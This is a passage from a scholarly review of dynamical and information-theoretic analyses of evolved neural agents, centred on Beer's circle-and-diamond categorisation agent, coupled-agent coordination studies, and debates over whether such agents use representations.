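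Two paths can seem to meet in a three-dimensional plot while remaining far apart in the other 13 dimensions. Beer therefore checked other combinations of variables, and the bundles met in those too. Different paths of a deterministic system can get very close but normally don't become identical. Here they get close enough to stay together until the object lands.

As the object changes from a circle to a diamond, the bundles keep their basic shape but each scan happens earlier in the fall, so they seem to unwind. More and more trajectories move outwards instead of meeting on the midline. At α = 0.5 the bundles no longer meet. At about α = 0.8 they begin to meet at their third crossing, and the agent starts catching objects again, which produces the odd peak in the labelling curve near α = 0.85. For a full diamond, the bundles cross only twice before they separate.

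The bundles so far redescribe behaviour that Beer had already measured, but they can also be used to predict how the agent will respond to objects it has never met. If wider objects unwind the bundles further, the bundles should next meet at the second crossing and then at the first, so diamonds wider than the normal one should produce two more catching peaks. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both peaks.

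| Width of the object | Where the bundles meet | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to about 33 | Fourth crossing | Selected by evolution |
| Around 40 | Third crossing | Known before the analysis |
| About 47.7 to 54.5 | Second crossing | Predicted, then found |
| From about 59 | First crossing | Predicted, then found |

The trajectories also agreed with the prediction. At a width of 51.2 the bundles met at the second crossing, at 54.8 they had unwound past it, and at 66 they met at the first. The prediction was risky because the earlier tests gave no other reason to expect the agent to catch a diamond 50 units wide. But it did not include the widths at which the peaks would appear, and Beer does not assign any crossing to the much weaker return of catching near α = 0.6.

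### Holding the object still

The bundles show where the trajectories go but not why. To find the cause, Beer separated how the object's position affects the agent's movement from how that movement changes the object's position relative to the agent.

If an object stays at one point in the agent's field of view, the sensory input is constant and the network's equilibria can be calculated. Beer found that the network has no other kind of attractor for any object position. An equilibrium has 14 coordinates, but only the outputs of the two motor neurons affect movement, so each one reduces to a single steady-state velocity:

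$$V(x,y) = 5\,\big(o_{13}^{*} - o_{14}^{*}\big)$$

where the asterisks mark the values at equilibrium. Repeating this for every position produces a map of the velocity that the agent would eventually adopt if the object stayed where it was.

The map has centring regions, where the agent would move towards the object, and avoidance regions, where it would move away. A still zone in the middle has a steady-state velocity of zero. In some places the network has more than one stable equilibrium, so the eventual velocity depends on the network's earlier state.

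The still zone begins at the height where an object directly overhead crosses the five middle rays. For a diamond of width *w*, this height is *mw*/2, where *m* is the slope of the outer two of those five rays. If the seven rays are evenly spaced over the agent's 30-degree field of view, these two lean 10 degrees from the vertical and *m* is about 5.67. The still zone then starts at a height of 85 for a diamond as wide as the circle, and at 120 for the normal diamond. As the diamond gets wider, the avoidance regions on either side of the still zone's lower part also grow and reach higher into the field of view.

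Beer then drew the actual trajectories over the map. A falling circle begins in a centring region and the agent moves towards the circle, but overshoots because its neurons take time to respond to the changing input. The centring region on the other side turns the agent back. After further scans, the circle enters the still zone when the agent is moving slowly enough to stop there.

With a diamond, the first part of the movement is similar. At the second reversal, where a circle would still be in a centring region, the diamond passes through the top of the enlarged avoidance region, and the agent pauses instead of turning back towards the midline. A centring region then briefly pushes the agent inwards, but the avoidance region pushes it out again permanently. Width matters even though no sensor measures it, because it determines which rays the object crosses at each position, and so where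 the regions lie.

The map also helps to explain when the catching peaks begin. For an object 30 units wide, the fourth crossing happens on average 13.6 units below the top of the still zone. Beer assumed that catching starts whenever a crossing gets that far inside. If a crossing happens at height $y_k$, the corresponding peak should then start at a width of

$$w = \frac{2\,(y_k + 13.6)}{m}$$

The calculated widths were fairly accurate for all three odd peaks. Beer took the figure of 13.6 from the agent's normal catching and did not adjust it to fit the peaks. But he presents the calculation after the measured peaks, so it is better evidence that the mechanism is right than that the map can be used to predict unobserved behaviour.

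One feature of the map did allow a simple prediction. Outer avoidance regions appear for both circles and diamonds, which implies that the agent should avoid any object that starts far enough to the side, and it did.

### Why slow neurons make the agent scan

A model with just two equations shows how lag can turn steady approach into scanning. Suppose that the steady-state velocity at distance *x* is −*kx*, so the agent always heads for the object, and that its actual velocity *v* approaches this value with a time constant τ:

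$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v, \qquad \tau\frac{dv}{dt} = -kx - v$$

With no lag, the distance shrinks smoothly to zero. With lag, the solution depends on the roots of

$$\tau\lambda^2 + \lambda + k = 0$$

which are complex when *k*τ is greater than 1/4. The agent then overshoots and swings back, like a weight on a spring. If *k* = 1 and the agent starts from rest, it overshoots by 16% of the starting distance when τ = 1 and by 44% when τ = 4. When τ is 0.25 or less, it does not overshoot at all.

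The real agent's steady-state velocity also changes with the object's height and jumps where a ray starts or stops touching the object, but the principle is the same. Beer calls the lag "neuronal inertia". When he made the interneurons faster by reducing their time constants, the agent's ability to discriminate fell sharply. The agent therefore depends on its slow response, and treating the lag as a small correction to the map would miss an essential part of the mechanism.

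Mistimed scans account for the agent's errors. When a circle starts in either of the two valleys of poor performance, the scan is delayed, which takes the circle through enough of an avoidance region to carry it out of the still zone. When a diamond starts close to the centreline, the delay traps it in the still zone, and the agent catches it. The map also explains the jagged results when Beer swapped a circle for a diamond partway down. A swap replaces one map with the other, and the outcome depends on the object's position and the network's state at that moment. These explanations are plausible, but Beer worked them out after seeing the behaviour.

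There is a risk in explaining behaviour by a map plus a lag. Whenever the agent does something that the map does not suggest, one can blame the lag. Beer addressed this by following the network's state through the still zone in four trials:

| Trial | What happens in the still zone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal circle | After a small swing, the agent's velocity reaches zero | Caught |
| Circle from a valley of poor performance | The swing is larger and carries the circle out of the zone | Avoided |
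| Normal diamond | The diamond leaves before the network's state has changed much | Avoided |
| Diamond from close to the centreline | The velocity goes to zero even more directly than for a normal circle | Caught |

In all four trials, the network moves toward an equilibrium at which the agent would stop, although this equilibrium differs slightly between circles and diamonds. The outcome depends on the network's state when it enters the zone and on how long the object remains there, so a map of steady-state velocities could not separate the catches from the avoidances.

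### From the map to the connections

In the third stage, Beer used the network's wiring to explain the map. He first calculated how each interneuron would respond to a circle at every position if the interneuron received signals only from the sensors. Interneurons 8, 9, 11 and 12 each respond mainly to objects on one side. When the circle crosses the five middle rays or all seven, inhibition from the sensors outweighs excitation and none of the four responds, which produces the still zone.

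Beer then added the connections between interneurons. Interneurons 8 and 12 excite themselves and inhibit each other, which creates the central region with more than one stable equilibrium. Inhibition between 8 and 11, and between 9 and 12, creates similar regions further out. Each interneuron drives the agent in one direction by exciting one motor neuron and inhibiting the other. Adding up the velocities that the four interneurons would produce separately gives a map very close to that of the whole network. This close match was not guaranteed, because the logistic function is nonlinear, so the combined effect of two inputs generally differs from the sum of their separate effects.

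The sum accounts for the steady-state velocities but not for how a scan ends. During a normal circle trial, usually only one of the four interneurons is active at a time, probably because nearly all of them inhibit one another. For a circle that starts on the right, they become active in the order 11, 12, 9, 8, 11, 9, 12. Interneuron 9 is active whenever the circle moves from left to right across the field of view. Sensors 1, 2 and 4 excite it, and sensors 5, 6 and 7 normally switch it off once the circle reaches the right side.

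On the last scan, interneuron 9 switches off early. Interneuron 12 becomes active as the circle approaches the midline, strongly inhibits interneuron 9 and drives the motors the other way. Beer concluded that this early switch-off leaves the circle in the still zone.

### Cutting one connection for a moment

If that conclusion is correct, the agent should miss the circle when interneuron 12 cannot inhibit interneuron 9 at the critical time. Beer tested this by cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as the circle entered the still zone on the final scan. Interneuron 9 stayed active for about as long as in earlier scans, and the agent moved past the circle. The agent then avoided the circle much as it would avoid a diamond, but one scan later.

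The prediction is stronger evidence than a fall in fitness after an ordinary lesion because it specified the connection, the moment and the effect on both the neuron and the behaviour. A permanent cut would have been harder to interpret because interneurons 9 and 12 are also active earlier in the trial, so the cut would probably have altered the scans that bring the circle to the still zone.

The changed behaviour alone would be weaker evidence, because the agent may be sensitive to almost any disturbance at that moment. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper, Fitzpatrick describes a similar agent that he evolved independently. He gave its interneurons "kicks" (small, sudden changes in activity) at different times while a diamond was falling. During one short period, a kick to either of two interneurons could make the agent treat the diamond as a circle. Kicks to the other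 three had little effect at any time. Reversing an agent's choice during a critical period therefore may not show what the disturbed neuron normally does.

In Beer's experiment, the longer activity of interneuron 9 helps to rule out a general disturbance as the explanation, because the proposed mechanism predicts this activity and a general disturbance need not produce it. Cutting other connections at the same moment would be a further check. If most of those cuts also made the agent avoid circles, that would suggest the avoidance depended more on the timing of the cut than on the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9.

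### How far the method can be trusted

A map made with a stationary object is exact for a moving agent only in the limit where the network responds much faster than its input changes, which is called timescale separation. Beer's agent does not meet this condition because its neurons and sensory input change at similar rates, so Beer also had to analyse individual trajectories. In a later talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer says that researchers need to address the transient nature and multiple timescales of coupled systems.

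The sensors also complicate the analysis, because their input jumps from zero to a positive value, or back, when the edge of an object crosses a ray. This divides the agent's field of view into cells with straight borders. Within a cell, the network's equilibria change smoothly as the object moves, so an analyst can follow them in small steps. At a border, an equilibrium can jump or disappear without the gradual changes that precede a bifurcation. The neurons' states do not jump, but an analysis that treated the whole field as smooth would be wrong at the borders, where the agent's sensory input changes most.

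Choosing plots by eye could also mislead, because a plot chosen for clarity might emphasise a pattern that matters little to the behaviour. Beer selected *x*, *y* and interneuron 9 for clarity. To follow the network through the still zone, Beer used the second principal component of the neuron outputs, the direction in which they vary most after the first, because the curves overlapped less than with the first. The extra catching peaks are good evidence that the bundles matter to the behaviour, since Beer predicted the peaks from the plot and then tested the prediction on the agent.

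It is much less certain that other agents would work in the same way. Beer analysed only the best one and says that a study of many successful agents for this task remained to be done. All the agents Fitzpatrick evolved for the task used the object's width in some way, and the one he analysed, like Beer's, began by moving towards the object. But it committed to a decision during a single short period, whereas Beer's agent seemed to make and reverse its decision several times.

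Fitzpatrick also found a different mechanism for measuring width. For an object that started on the right, only two of the seven sensors mattered much for telling the shapes apart. Their periods of activity overlapped with a diamond but had a gap between them with a circle. Artificially changing the length of this gap could shift the agent's behaviour all the way from catching to avoiding. In tests with objects up to 60 units wide, the agent caught those about 20 to 30 units wide and avoided all others. Beer's agent has two extra catching peaks in that range and the start of a third, so the extra peaks appear to be peculiar to one evolved solution. However, Fitzpatrick's agent had a wider field of view, which may account for some of the difference.

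Even the lag may not be necessary for this kind of task. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, reanalysed Beer's kind of agent and found that agents with no internal states can also perform well. Beer's experiment with faster interneurons is consistent with this, because it shows only that one particular agent needs its lag.

### Two evolved agents coupled to each other

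A falling object follows the same course whatever the agent does, but with a second agent present, each agent's movements alter what the other senses and therefore what the other does next. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction*, studied this with two agents that move along an endless line. Each is 40 units wide and has a single sensor, which is on only when the agents' centres are less than 20 units apart. The sensor therefore does not indicate the other agent's direction or speed.

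Both agents have the same three-neuron CTRNN but face opposite ways. Their score depends on how far from the start they last cross each other in a trial of 50 time units, so they have to find each other, settle on a common direction and travel together. Noise affects the motors and reverses the sensor reading 5% of the time. A pair's fitness is its worst score over 15 starting positions.

Froese and Di Paolo recorded one agent's movements during the best pair's most successful trial, then let the other agent interact with the recording. Over 150 trials each, the mean score was 268 with a live partner and 19 with the recording, although the recording came from a trial that scored 321. Other recordings gave the same result. The live agent began each trial in the same state as in the original, so if the researchers had also replayed the same noise, the original trial would have been repeated.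 The interaction fails because small deviations grow when the recording cannot respond to them, whereas a live partner's responses allow the pair to recover.

The networks are small enough to show how this happens. During coordinated travel, the output of the third neuron stays at 1, so only the two motor neurons need analysing. For each sensor reading they have one stable equilibrium. The published equilibria and motor gains give the agent's velocity in each state:

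| State of the motor neurons | Outputs (left, right) | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with the sensor off | 0.30, 0 | About 35 to the left |
| Equilibrium with the sensor on | 0.95, 1 | About 22 to the right |
| Near the state seen during coordinated travel | 0, 1 | About 69 to the right |

A mean score of 268 corresponds to about 54 units of distance per unit of time, much faster than either equilibrium would allow in that direction. The agents can travel this fast only because the sensor keeps switching on and off, and each change redirects the network before it reaches an equilibrium. With the recording, contact lasts too long, so the network almost reaches the "on" equilibrium, the agent slows down and its partner leaves it behind. Without further contact, the network settles near the "off" equilibrium and the agent travels the wrong way.

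Froese and Di Paolo's experiment modelled one by Murray and Trevarthen (1985), in which two-month-old infants became distressed or withdrawn when a recording replaced the live video of their mother. Some psychologists have suggested that infants have an innate ability to detect whether someone is responding to them. The evolved agents' coordination also broke down, although they were never selected to detect this, which shows that the breakdown does not require a special detector. Froese and Di Paolo do not claim that infants work like their agents, but they do claim that the results point to the "autonomy" of the interaction process. That claim seems unnecessary, because although the behaviour depends on both agents, the two networks, their positions and the noise are enough to explain it.

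Continued interaction does not always require a responsive partner, either. Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023), in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, evolved pairs of agents to find each other on a ring that also contained fixed objects and "shadows", which copied an agent's movements at a distance but could sense nothing. Twenty-six networks still performed almost perfectly in much stricter tests. The researchers paired one of them with a decoy that moved back and forth at a fixed rate. The agent kept crossing the decoy as if it were a partner at various combinations of frequency and amplitude. Oddly, the combination that matched the agent's own movements with a real partner was not among them.

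Merritt and colleagues had also replaced the usual on/off sensor with one whose signal rose smoothly as another body approached, which avoids the jumps at sensor edges. This let them hold the sensor at any value between 0 and 1 and follow the network's attractors from one value to the next. In the agent they analysed in detail, a limit cycle appeared at a sensor value of 0.12 and disappeared a little above 0.5. The agent kept crossing its partner because the sensor repeatedly switched the agent's direction of movement. When they plotted the network's actual states over its attractors, they found that the limit cycle had no important role. Among the 26 networks, having a limit cycle did not predict whether a pair would go on crossing.

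As Merritt and colleagues acknowledge, they looked at only three dimensions of a seven-dimensional coupled system, so the two agents together may have an attractor that neither has alone. Holding the sensor input constant cannot reveal such an attractor, because it removes the partner from the analysis.

Some pairs with different networks could also find each other. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, mixed pairs of three-neuron agents averaged 0.78 and mixed pairs of four-neuron agents averaged 0.84. Most pairs either did well or failed, and some did better when the agents swapped places on the ring. Success with an identical partner therefore does not show that an agent can recognise other agents in general.

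Severino, Winkler and Barwich, in *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions*, used a similar task to study partners that run at different speeds. They evolved 111 highly reliable three-neuron networks. In the agent they describe, the network has one stable state when the sensor is off and two when it is fully on. A shadow passes too quickly for the network to get near either "on" state. A fixed object and a live partner both switch the sensor repeatedly, which carries the network into a different part of its state space. The swings die down with a partner, and the two agents drift along together, but with a fixed object the swings continue until the agent moves past it.

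Severino and colleagues then sped up or slowed down one partner while leaving the other unchanged. This agent, and others with a similar mechanism, could usually cope with speed differences of up to about tenfold. Beyond that, the faster agent's network responded to its slow partner almost exactly as it did to a fixed object, and the slower agent's network responded to its fast partner as it did to a shadow.

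The experiment changed how fast the partner moved as well as how fast its neurons responded, so the breakdown may occur simply because an agent cannot stay close to something that moves ten times as fast. Keeping both agents' maximum speeds the same and changing only the neurons' time constants would separate the two effects. The researchers also changed the partner's speed by changing the size of the time steps in its simulation, up to 50 times the original. Larger steps are less accurate, and Merritt and colleagues found that most agents evolved with large steps failed when tested with smaller ones. Repeating the test with smaller steps for both agents would show whether any of the failures with fast partners come from simulation error.

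## Whether dynamical analysis explains, and whether it finds representations

There have been two disputes over Beer's analysis of the circle-catching agent. One is whether trajectories, attractors and velocity maps explain the agent's behaviour or only redescribe it mathematically. The other is whether anything inside the agent represents the falling object, its width or a decision about it.

### Description or explanation

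The argument against dynamical explanation goes like this:

1. To explain a behaviour, one has to name the parts of the mechanism and what each of them does.
2. A dynamical analysis describes how the state of a whole system changes over time.
3. Such a description does not assign particular jobs to particular parts.
4. Therefore it redescribes the behaviour without explaining it.

Beer has two replies. The first is that his analysis made predictions. A summary of the 24 evaluation trials would not have implied that the agent catches diamonds 50 units wide, or that cutting one connection at one moment makes it miss a circle. The second is that his analysis decomposes the system. He agrees that anyone who wants more than "mere characterization" of a coupled system has to break it into components and study how they interact, so he rejects the third premise, not the first. He separates the agent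 from its environment, then identifies interneurons 9 and 12 and what the connection between them does.

Prediction alone is not enough for an explanation. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) evolved Markov brains, the networks of on/off neurons that Tehrani-Saleh later used to study time perception. They reduced one network that did its task perfectly to eight logical rules. Each rule gives one neuron's next state from the present states of the neurons that affect it, so together the rules predict everything the network will do with a given input. They also specify the parts and what each does at every step. Yet Marstaller and colleagues use this network to illustrate "epistemically opaque" designs, which people do not understand at a fundamental level. The rules do not show how the neurons' activity leads the network to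 catch the right blocks. Beer's analysis makes that connection by tracing a catch back through the still zone to the early switch-off of interneuron 9.

Smooth equations with influences in both directions can describe systems that separate neatly into parts as well as systems that do not. A critic therefore cannot conclude that no job belongs to one part just because every part of a coupled system continuously affects every other. Researchers have to try a separation and test it, as Beer did by holding the object still and later by cutting the connection. Beer accepts that researchers may have to expect less from explanations in terms of components, because the agent and its surroundings change at similar rates. For example, there may be no answer to how much of a catch is due to the network and how much to the arrangement of the rays.

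Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, also argue that Beer's models can provide genuine dynamical explanations. They see a second use for the models in revealing misconceptions about behaviours that people had expected to involve internal representations.

de Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, are sympathetic to Beer but think that the equations need a companion. They ask whether someone who had only the dynamical description could work out that the agent catches circles and avoids diamonds, and suspect that it would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. This seems right, but it is not an objection to the explanation itself. It shows that one has to know what the agent achieves before one can ask how it does so. Nor do de Pinedo and Noble want to bring back internal representations. They would keep words such as "knowledge" and "meaning",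 but apply them to the agent and its environment together.

### Knowing that one is making a mistake

In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary published with Beer's paper, the philosopher Andy Clark admires the analysis but doubts that it will extend to more sophisticated agents. Clark starts from Beer's plot of *x*, *y* and the output of interneuron 9, which Beer could make because the method treats bodily, neural and environmental variables alike. Clark worries that some influences on behaviour are special, and that treating them all alike hides this.

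Clark's example is a child who plays the circle-and-diamond task as a video game. Sometimes the child makes a move, knows at once that it is wrong and cannot correct it. An explanation ought to distinguish what the child knows from what the child's hand does. One way to do so is to say that something in the process represents the goal of reaching the circle, even though it failed to control the movement. Clark treats influences as special when they affect action by changing what someone thinks, judges or remembers. These influences need not be neural, since people also keep track of numbers on their fingers or on paper.

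Beer's agent makes no judgement apart from its movement, so his analysis does not leave one out. Clark's argument applies to agents that both move and make separate judgements. Even for those agents, a dynamical analysis could distinguish the variables that drive the hand from those that drive the child's verbal report, and show that the two groups conflict. This would leave open whether the second group should count as a representation. An evolved agent with separate outputs for moving and answering would be a good test case. The simulated arm of Tuci and colleagues is close to one, and an analyst could look for trials in which it signals "sphere" while handling the object as it usually handles an ellipsoid.

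Clark also objects to Beer's account of decisions. Beer swapped the falling object for one of a different shape, and counted the agent as having decided only if the swap no longer changed the outcome. Clark describes this criterion as something like "irreversible commitment to a specific response", and points out that people often decide firmly and then change their minds. By that standard, the agent might have decided early and reversed its decision after the swap, which Beer's test cannot distinguish from not having decided.

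### Beer's case against representations

Beer's argument about representation is separate from the argument about explanation, and one can accept either without the other. It has four steps:

1. A representation is an identifiable internal state that stands in for something, has a consistent meaning and directly affects what the system does.
2. If the agent represented circles, corners, width or its own decision, some neuron or group of neurons would play that part.
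3. The analysis found no such neuron or group.
4. Therefore there is no good reason to describe the agent as using representations.

The evidence for the third step is that the interneurons are active at several times, and in several contexts, during both circle and diamond trials. Beer found no circle or corner detectors, no evidence that any combination of interneurons represents width, and no straightforward neural counterpart to the decision. In his view, an interneuron's activity matters because of how it shapes the agent's movement and sensitivity to later input.

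The definition in the first step is deliberately demanding. Every physical system has internal states that depend on its past, and few people would call them all representations. Different stimuli can also leave a network in the same state, so the state does not always identify the stimulus. Beer warns that if "representation" comes to mean only an internal state that correlates with something, the theory that cognition depends on representations loses its empirical force. He does not claim to have refuted that theory, because he thinks the word "representation" is too flexible for any one agent to refute it.

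The third step is the weakest. Neurons that are active for both shapes can still distinguish them by when they are active, how long they stay active or which others are active with them. Interneuron 9, for instance, is active on several scans of a circle, but what matters is how soon it switches off on the last one. Beer designed his analysis to explain the agent's movements, not to search every combination of neurons at every moment, so the fact that he found no code for width is only weak evidence that there is none.

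Bullock (2003), in *Making Room for Representation*, asks whether a dynamical analysis would reveal a representation if the agent had one. A description of a conventional AI program in terms of colliding atoms would not mention representations, although the program plainly uses them. If dynamical analysis has the same limitation, finding no representations in Beer's agent is no evidence that the agent lacks them. Bullock adds that a representation might correspond to something that matters to the agent but does not appear in our description of the task.

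A 2007 study by Beer's group partly answers Bullock. The group evolved agents that had to open their mouths for edible food and keep them shut for inedible food. Two smells predicted the two foods, but the pairing reversed from time to time without warning. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. The researchers recorded the neurons' states at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment, and found that the states fell into separate clusters. They could then summarise the network as a machine that moves between a few discrete states, with one cycle of states for each pairing. The same smell leads to different behaviour depending on the cycle, so the network's state records which pairing currently holds. The researchers stress that the machine summarises only the network's normal operation and is not equivalent to its dynamics. Still, the study shows that dynamical methods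 can find such a record when an agent has one.

Another reply is that Beer chose a task that does not require representations, because the object stays in the agent's field of view and the agent has little need for anything to stand in for it. Beer sees some truth in this, but answers that the object alone does not determine the behaviour, since its effect depends on the network's changing state. That answer shows that the agent needs more than its current input, but not that the task is a good test for representations.

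Mirolli examined this directly, defining representation as "standing in" for something, much as Beer does. Mirolli found no representations in agents that performed the simple categorisation task, but this result is not very informative because even agents without internal states do well at that task. After a simple change made the task depend more on absent information, the agents did have internal states that qualified as representations. In *Searching for Emergent Representations in Evolved Dynamical Systems*, Hope, Stoianov and Zorzi (2006) also found a candidate. Their foraging agents evolved to compare amounts of food and choose the larger, and one neuron passed their test for representing quantity through its average activity. Together with the learning agents, these cases suggest that Beer's negative result reflects his task at least as much as evolved agents in general.

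### A second agent for the same task

Fitzpatrick also looked for representations in the agent that he evolved for Beer's task. The activity of all five interneurons correlated with the object's width, as expected, because every sensor feeds every interneuron and all the interneurons feed one another. He then looked for a code spread across the neurons by reducing the five activities to fewer dimensions in several ways, but did not find one.

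The largest differences between circle and diamond trials appeared late and were effects of the agent's behaviour. By then, the agent was close to the circle or far from the diamond, so its sensors received different input. Someone trying to read the object's shape from the neurons would probably succeed best at this stage, when the information could no longer have contributed to the choice.

During a short period earlier in the fall, a kick to either of two interneurons could reverse the agent's choice. Fitzpatrick concedes that the interneurons' state at this time resembles a representation, because it correlates with the object and affects what the agent does. But he prefers to call it a bifurcation because the state has this meaning only briefly, the critical period shifts with the object's distance, and a different pair of neurons is involved when the object starts on the other side.

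These reasons are not decisive. A computer program may store a number for a fraction of a second, at a different place in memory each time, and the number still represents something. But the program has a consistent way of finding and using the number, and Fitzpatrick found nothing comparable in the agent.

Fitzpatrick also argues that a representation has to be a representation for someone. One of his other agents had a neuron whose activity was high for diamonds and low for circles. He thinks an observer who says that this neuron represents shape must also find something within the agent that uses the representation. This demand is reasonable if the user can simply be the rest of the network. The question is then whether other neurons respond to the difference in activity in a way that helps the agent catch circles and avoid diamonds, which an experiment can answer.

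### Measuring information instead of looking for symbols

Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by measuring how much a neuron's activity reveals about the object. They use information theory, in which uncertainty is measured in bits. If a circle and a diamond are equally likely, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about which is falling. The mutual information between the shape *X* and a neuron's activity *Y* is the amount by which knowing the activity reduces that uncertainty:

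$$I(X:Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

Here *H*(*X*) is the initial uncertainty and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty left once the observer knows *Y*. Suppose a neuron is on in 90% of diamond trials and 10% of circle trials. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the neuron carries 0.53 bits about shape. The measure detects any statistical relationship, however irregular, and it works for groups of neurons as well as single ones.

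In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams published an analysis of a single evolved agent using both information theory and dynamical systems theory. The agent sees two objects fall one after the other, and must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The first object is gone by the time the agent must respond, so the complaint that the object is always in view does not apply to this task.

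Using information theory, they followed information about the first object's size from neuron to neuron and found where the network stored it until the second object appeared. Using dynamical analysis, they found that as the second object falls, all the trajectories at first head towards a single attractor. A bifurcation then produces two attractors, one for catching and one for avoiding. The two results fit together, because one neuron carried the most information about which object was larger when the catching and avoiding trajectories were furthest apart.

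Neither analysis is a simplified version of the other. A trajectory describes a single trial, but mutual information is defined only across many trials, because it depends on how activity varies with size. It therefore also depends on which sizes the experimenter presents and how often. Beer calls the two theories "lenses" on the same system. He also reports that some agents evolved largely disembodied strategies for this task and others strongly embodied ones. In the strongly embodied agents, measuring only the neurons could miss information held in the agent's position or movement.

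Marstaller and colleagues went further and proposed a measure of representation itself. They wanted to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose internal state matches the scene only because it copies the sensor. They therefore count only what the internal states *M* reveal about the environment *E* beyond what the sensors *S* already show:

$$R = H(E\mid S) - H(E\mid S,M)$$

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on a variant of Beer's task, in which a block two or four units wide falls diagonally across a grid. The agent has to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but its four sensors have a gap in the middle, so most sensor patterns are ambiguous. They report that agents need memory to succeed. They described the environment with four binary variables: whether any sensor is active, which side the block is on, how wide it is and which way it is moving.

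They ran evolution 200 times with Markov brains and 200 times with neural networks that had an evolvable wiring plan. After 10,000 generations, 18 of the Markov brains were perfect, while the best neural network was right in 77 of 80 trials. On average, *R* rose with fitness in both. Information about the block's width or direction was often spread over several neurons. The internal states held more information about the environment two steps earlier than about the present, which fits a task that requires the agent to compare successive views.

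The evidence that *R* measures something useful is mixed. Among the 200 final Markov brains, *R* and fitness had a correlation of 0.55, but among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that neural networks form memories less easily. Their method may also be partly responsible, because they reduced each neuron's continuous activity to 0 or 1 before calculating *R*. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their proof applies to very fine divisions of the scale, and a division into two can only lose information. *R* may therefore be too low for the neural networks.

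The measure also does not fully exclude the camera. A camera that kept the previous frame would have a positive *R* whenever that frame revealed something about a moving object that the current frame did not, such as its direction, even though the camera would do nothing with the information.

### From one neuron to another

Transfer entropy measures how activity in one part of a network helps to predict activity in another. For neurons A and B, it is the reduction in uncertainty about A's next state when one knows B's earlier state as well as A's own:

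$$T_{B\to A} = H(A_t\mid A_{t-1}) - H(A_t\mid A_{t-1},B_{t-d})$$

The delay *d* allows for the time a signal takes to have an effect. Unlike mutual information, this measure has a direction, since B may help predict A even if A does not help predict B.

Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, used it on agents whose interneurons communicate by spikes. The agents had the same body and seven rays as Beer's agents, but had to catch circles and avoid horizontal lines. The researchers ran evolution 100 times for each network size from one to six interneurons. One interneuron was never enough, and two worked as well as more. The best agent with three interneurons scored 97.8%.

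They calculated the transfer entropy between every pair of interneurons in each of this agent's 48 trials, then grouped the trials by similarity. Trials with circles resembled one another, as did trials with lines, so the network had different patterns of information flow for catching and avoiding. Evolved agents with more distinct patterns also had higher fitness.

Separate patterns could be a result of an agent's success rather than its cause. An agent that catches circles and avoids lines moves differently in the two cases, so its sensors receive different input and its neurons are likely to interact differently. An agent that treats both objects alike is less likely to show two patterns. Comparing only the part of each trial before the movements diverge would help to distinguish these possibilities.

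Transfer entropy can also suggest an influence where there is none. If a sensor excites B immediately and A one step later, B's activity helps predict A's even if no signal passes between them. In a simulated agent, the analyst can cut the connection from B to A and see whether A's activity changes.

### Information that the agent does not use

All these measures share a limitation. A neuron could carry a full bit about the object's shape and have no outgoing connections, in which case the information would be available to the analyst but not to the agent. The measures show what someone with access to the neurons could work out, so establishing that the agent uses the information takes an intervention. For a neuron that seems to carry information about shape, an analyst could proceed as follows:

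1. Compare circle and diamond trials at moments when the object is in the same position relative to the agent, so that the neuron's activity does not merely reflect where the agent has moved.
2. Clamp the neuron at its average for those moments. If the behaviour stays the same, the agent does not need the information in this neuron, although another neuron may carry it too.
3. In a circle trial, replace the neuron's activity with a recording from a diamond trial. If the network uses the neuron as a sign of shape, the agent should become more likely to avoid the circle.
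4. Repeat the replacement with a recording from a different circle trial. If this disrupts the catch just as often, the cause is the disturbance and not the information about shape.

Fitzpatrick's kicks resemble the third step without the fourth, so they do not show that the agent normally reads the object's width from those two interneurons. Marstaller and colleagues describe a cruder intervention for finding neurons that do nothing, in which they force each neuron on or off and check whether fitness changes. The same test on the neurons with the most information about width would show whether the agent depends on them. A change in fitness would not show what the agent uses those neurons for, so the analyst would also need the replacement test.

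If several neurons share the information, the analyst has to replace the activity of whole groups. Beer's agent has only five interneurons, which form 31 possible groups, so an analyst could test them all for any chosen moment in the fall.

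## From one small agent to populations and larger networks

Beer and Fitzpatrick each analysed a single agent for the circle-and-diamond task in depth. Two agents are too few to show which features are typical and which are accidental, so researchers can learn more by analysing a whole population. They can also check whether the same methods work on networks with hundreds of neurons. Most networks of that size are trained rather than evolved.

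### What many walking controllers had in common

Beer's group had explained individual walking controllers with dynamical modules, sets of neurons that switch together while the rest stay almost constant. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, asked what such controllers share. The researchers evolved three populations of central pattern generators (CPGs), circuits that produce a rhythm, with three, four or five neurons per network.

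Walking performance rose with the number of interneurons. The ten best networks of each size all divided into dynamical modules, each with more than one stable state. When a module switched states, it destabilised the next, and the last module destabilised the first, which kept the rhythm going. Many modules consisted of a single neuron, and in some cases the researchers could assign that neuron a specific function. In many networks, the grouping of neurons into modules changed during the step.

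The wiring and parameters, by contrast, varied a great deal. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher explain this by degeneracy, meaning that many different arrangements at one level produce the same result at the next. Different weights can produce the same dynamics, different patterns of motor activity can produce the same leg movement because of the body's mechanics, and different leg movements can produce the same average speed, which is all that fitness measures. In a passage from the paper's discussion, quoted in reading notes on the website enfascination, the researchers say they found general principles only at "a fairly high level of abstraction" and saw only variability at lower levels.

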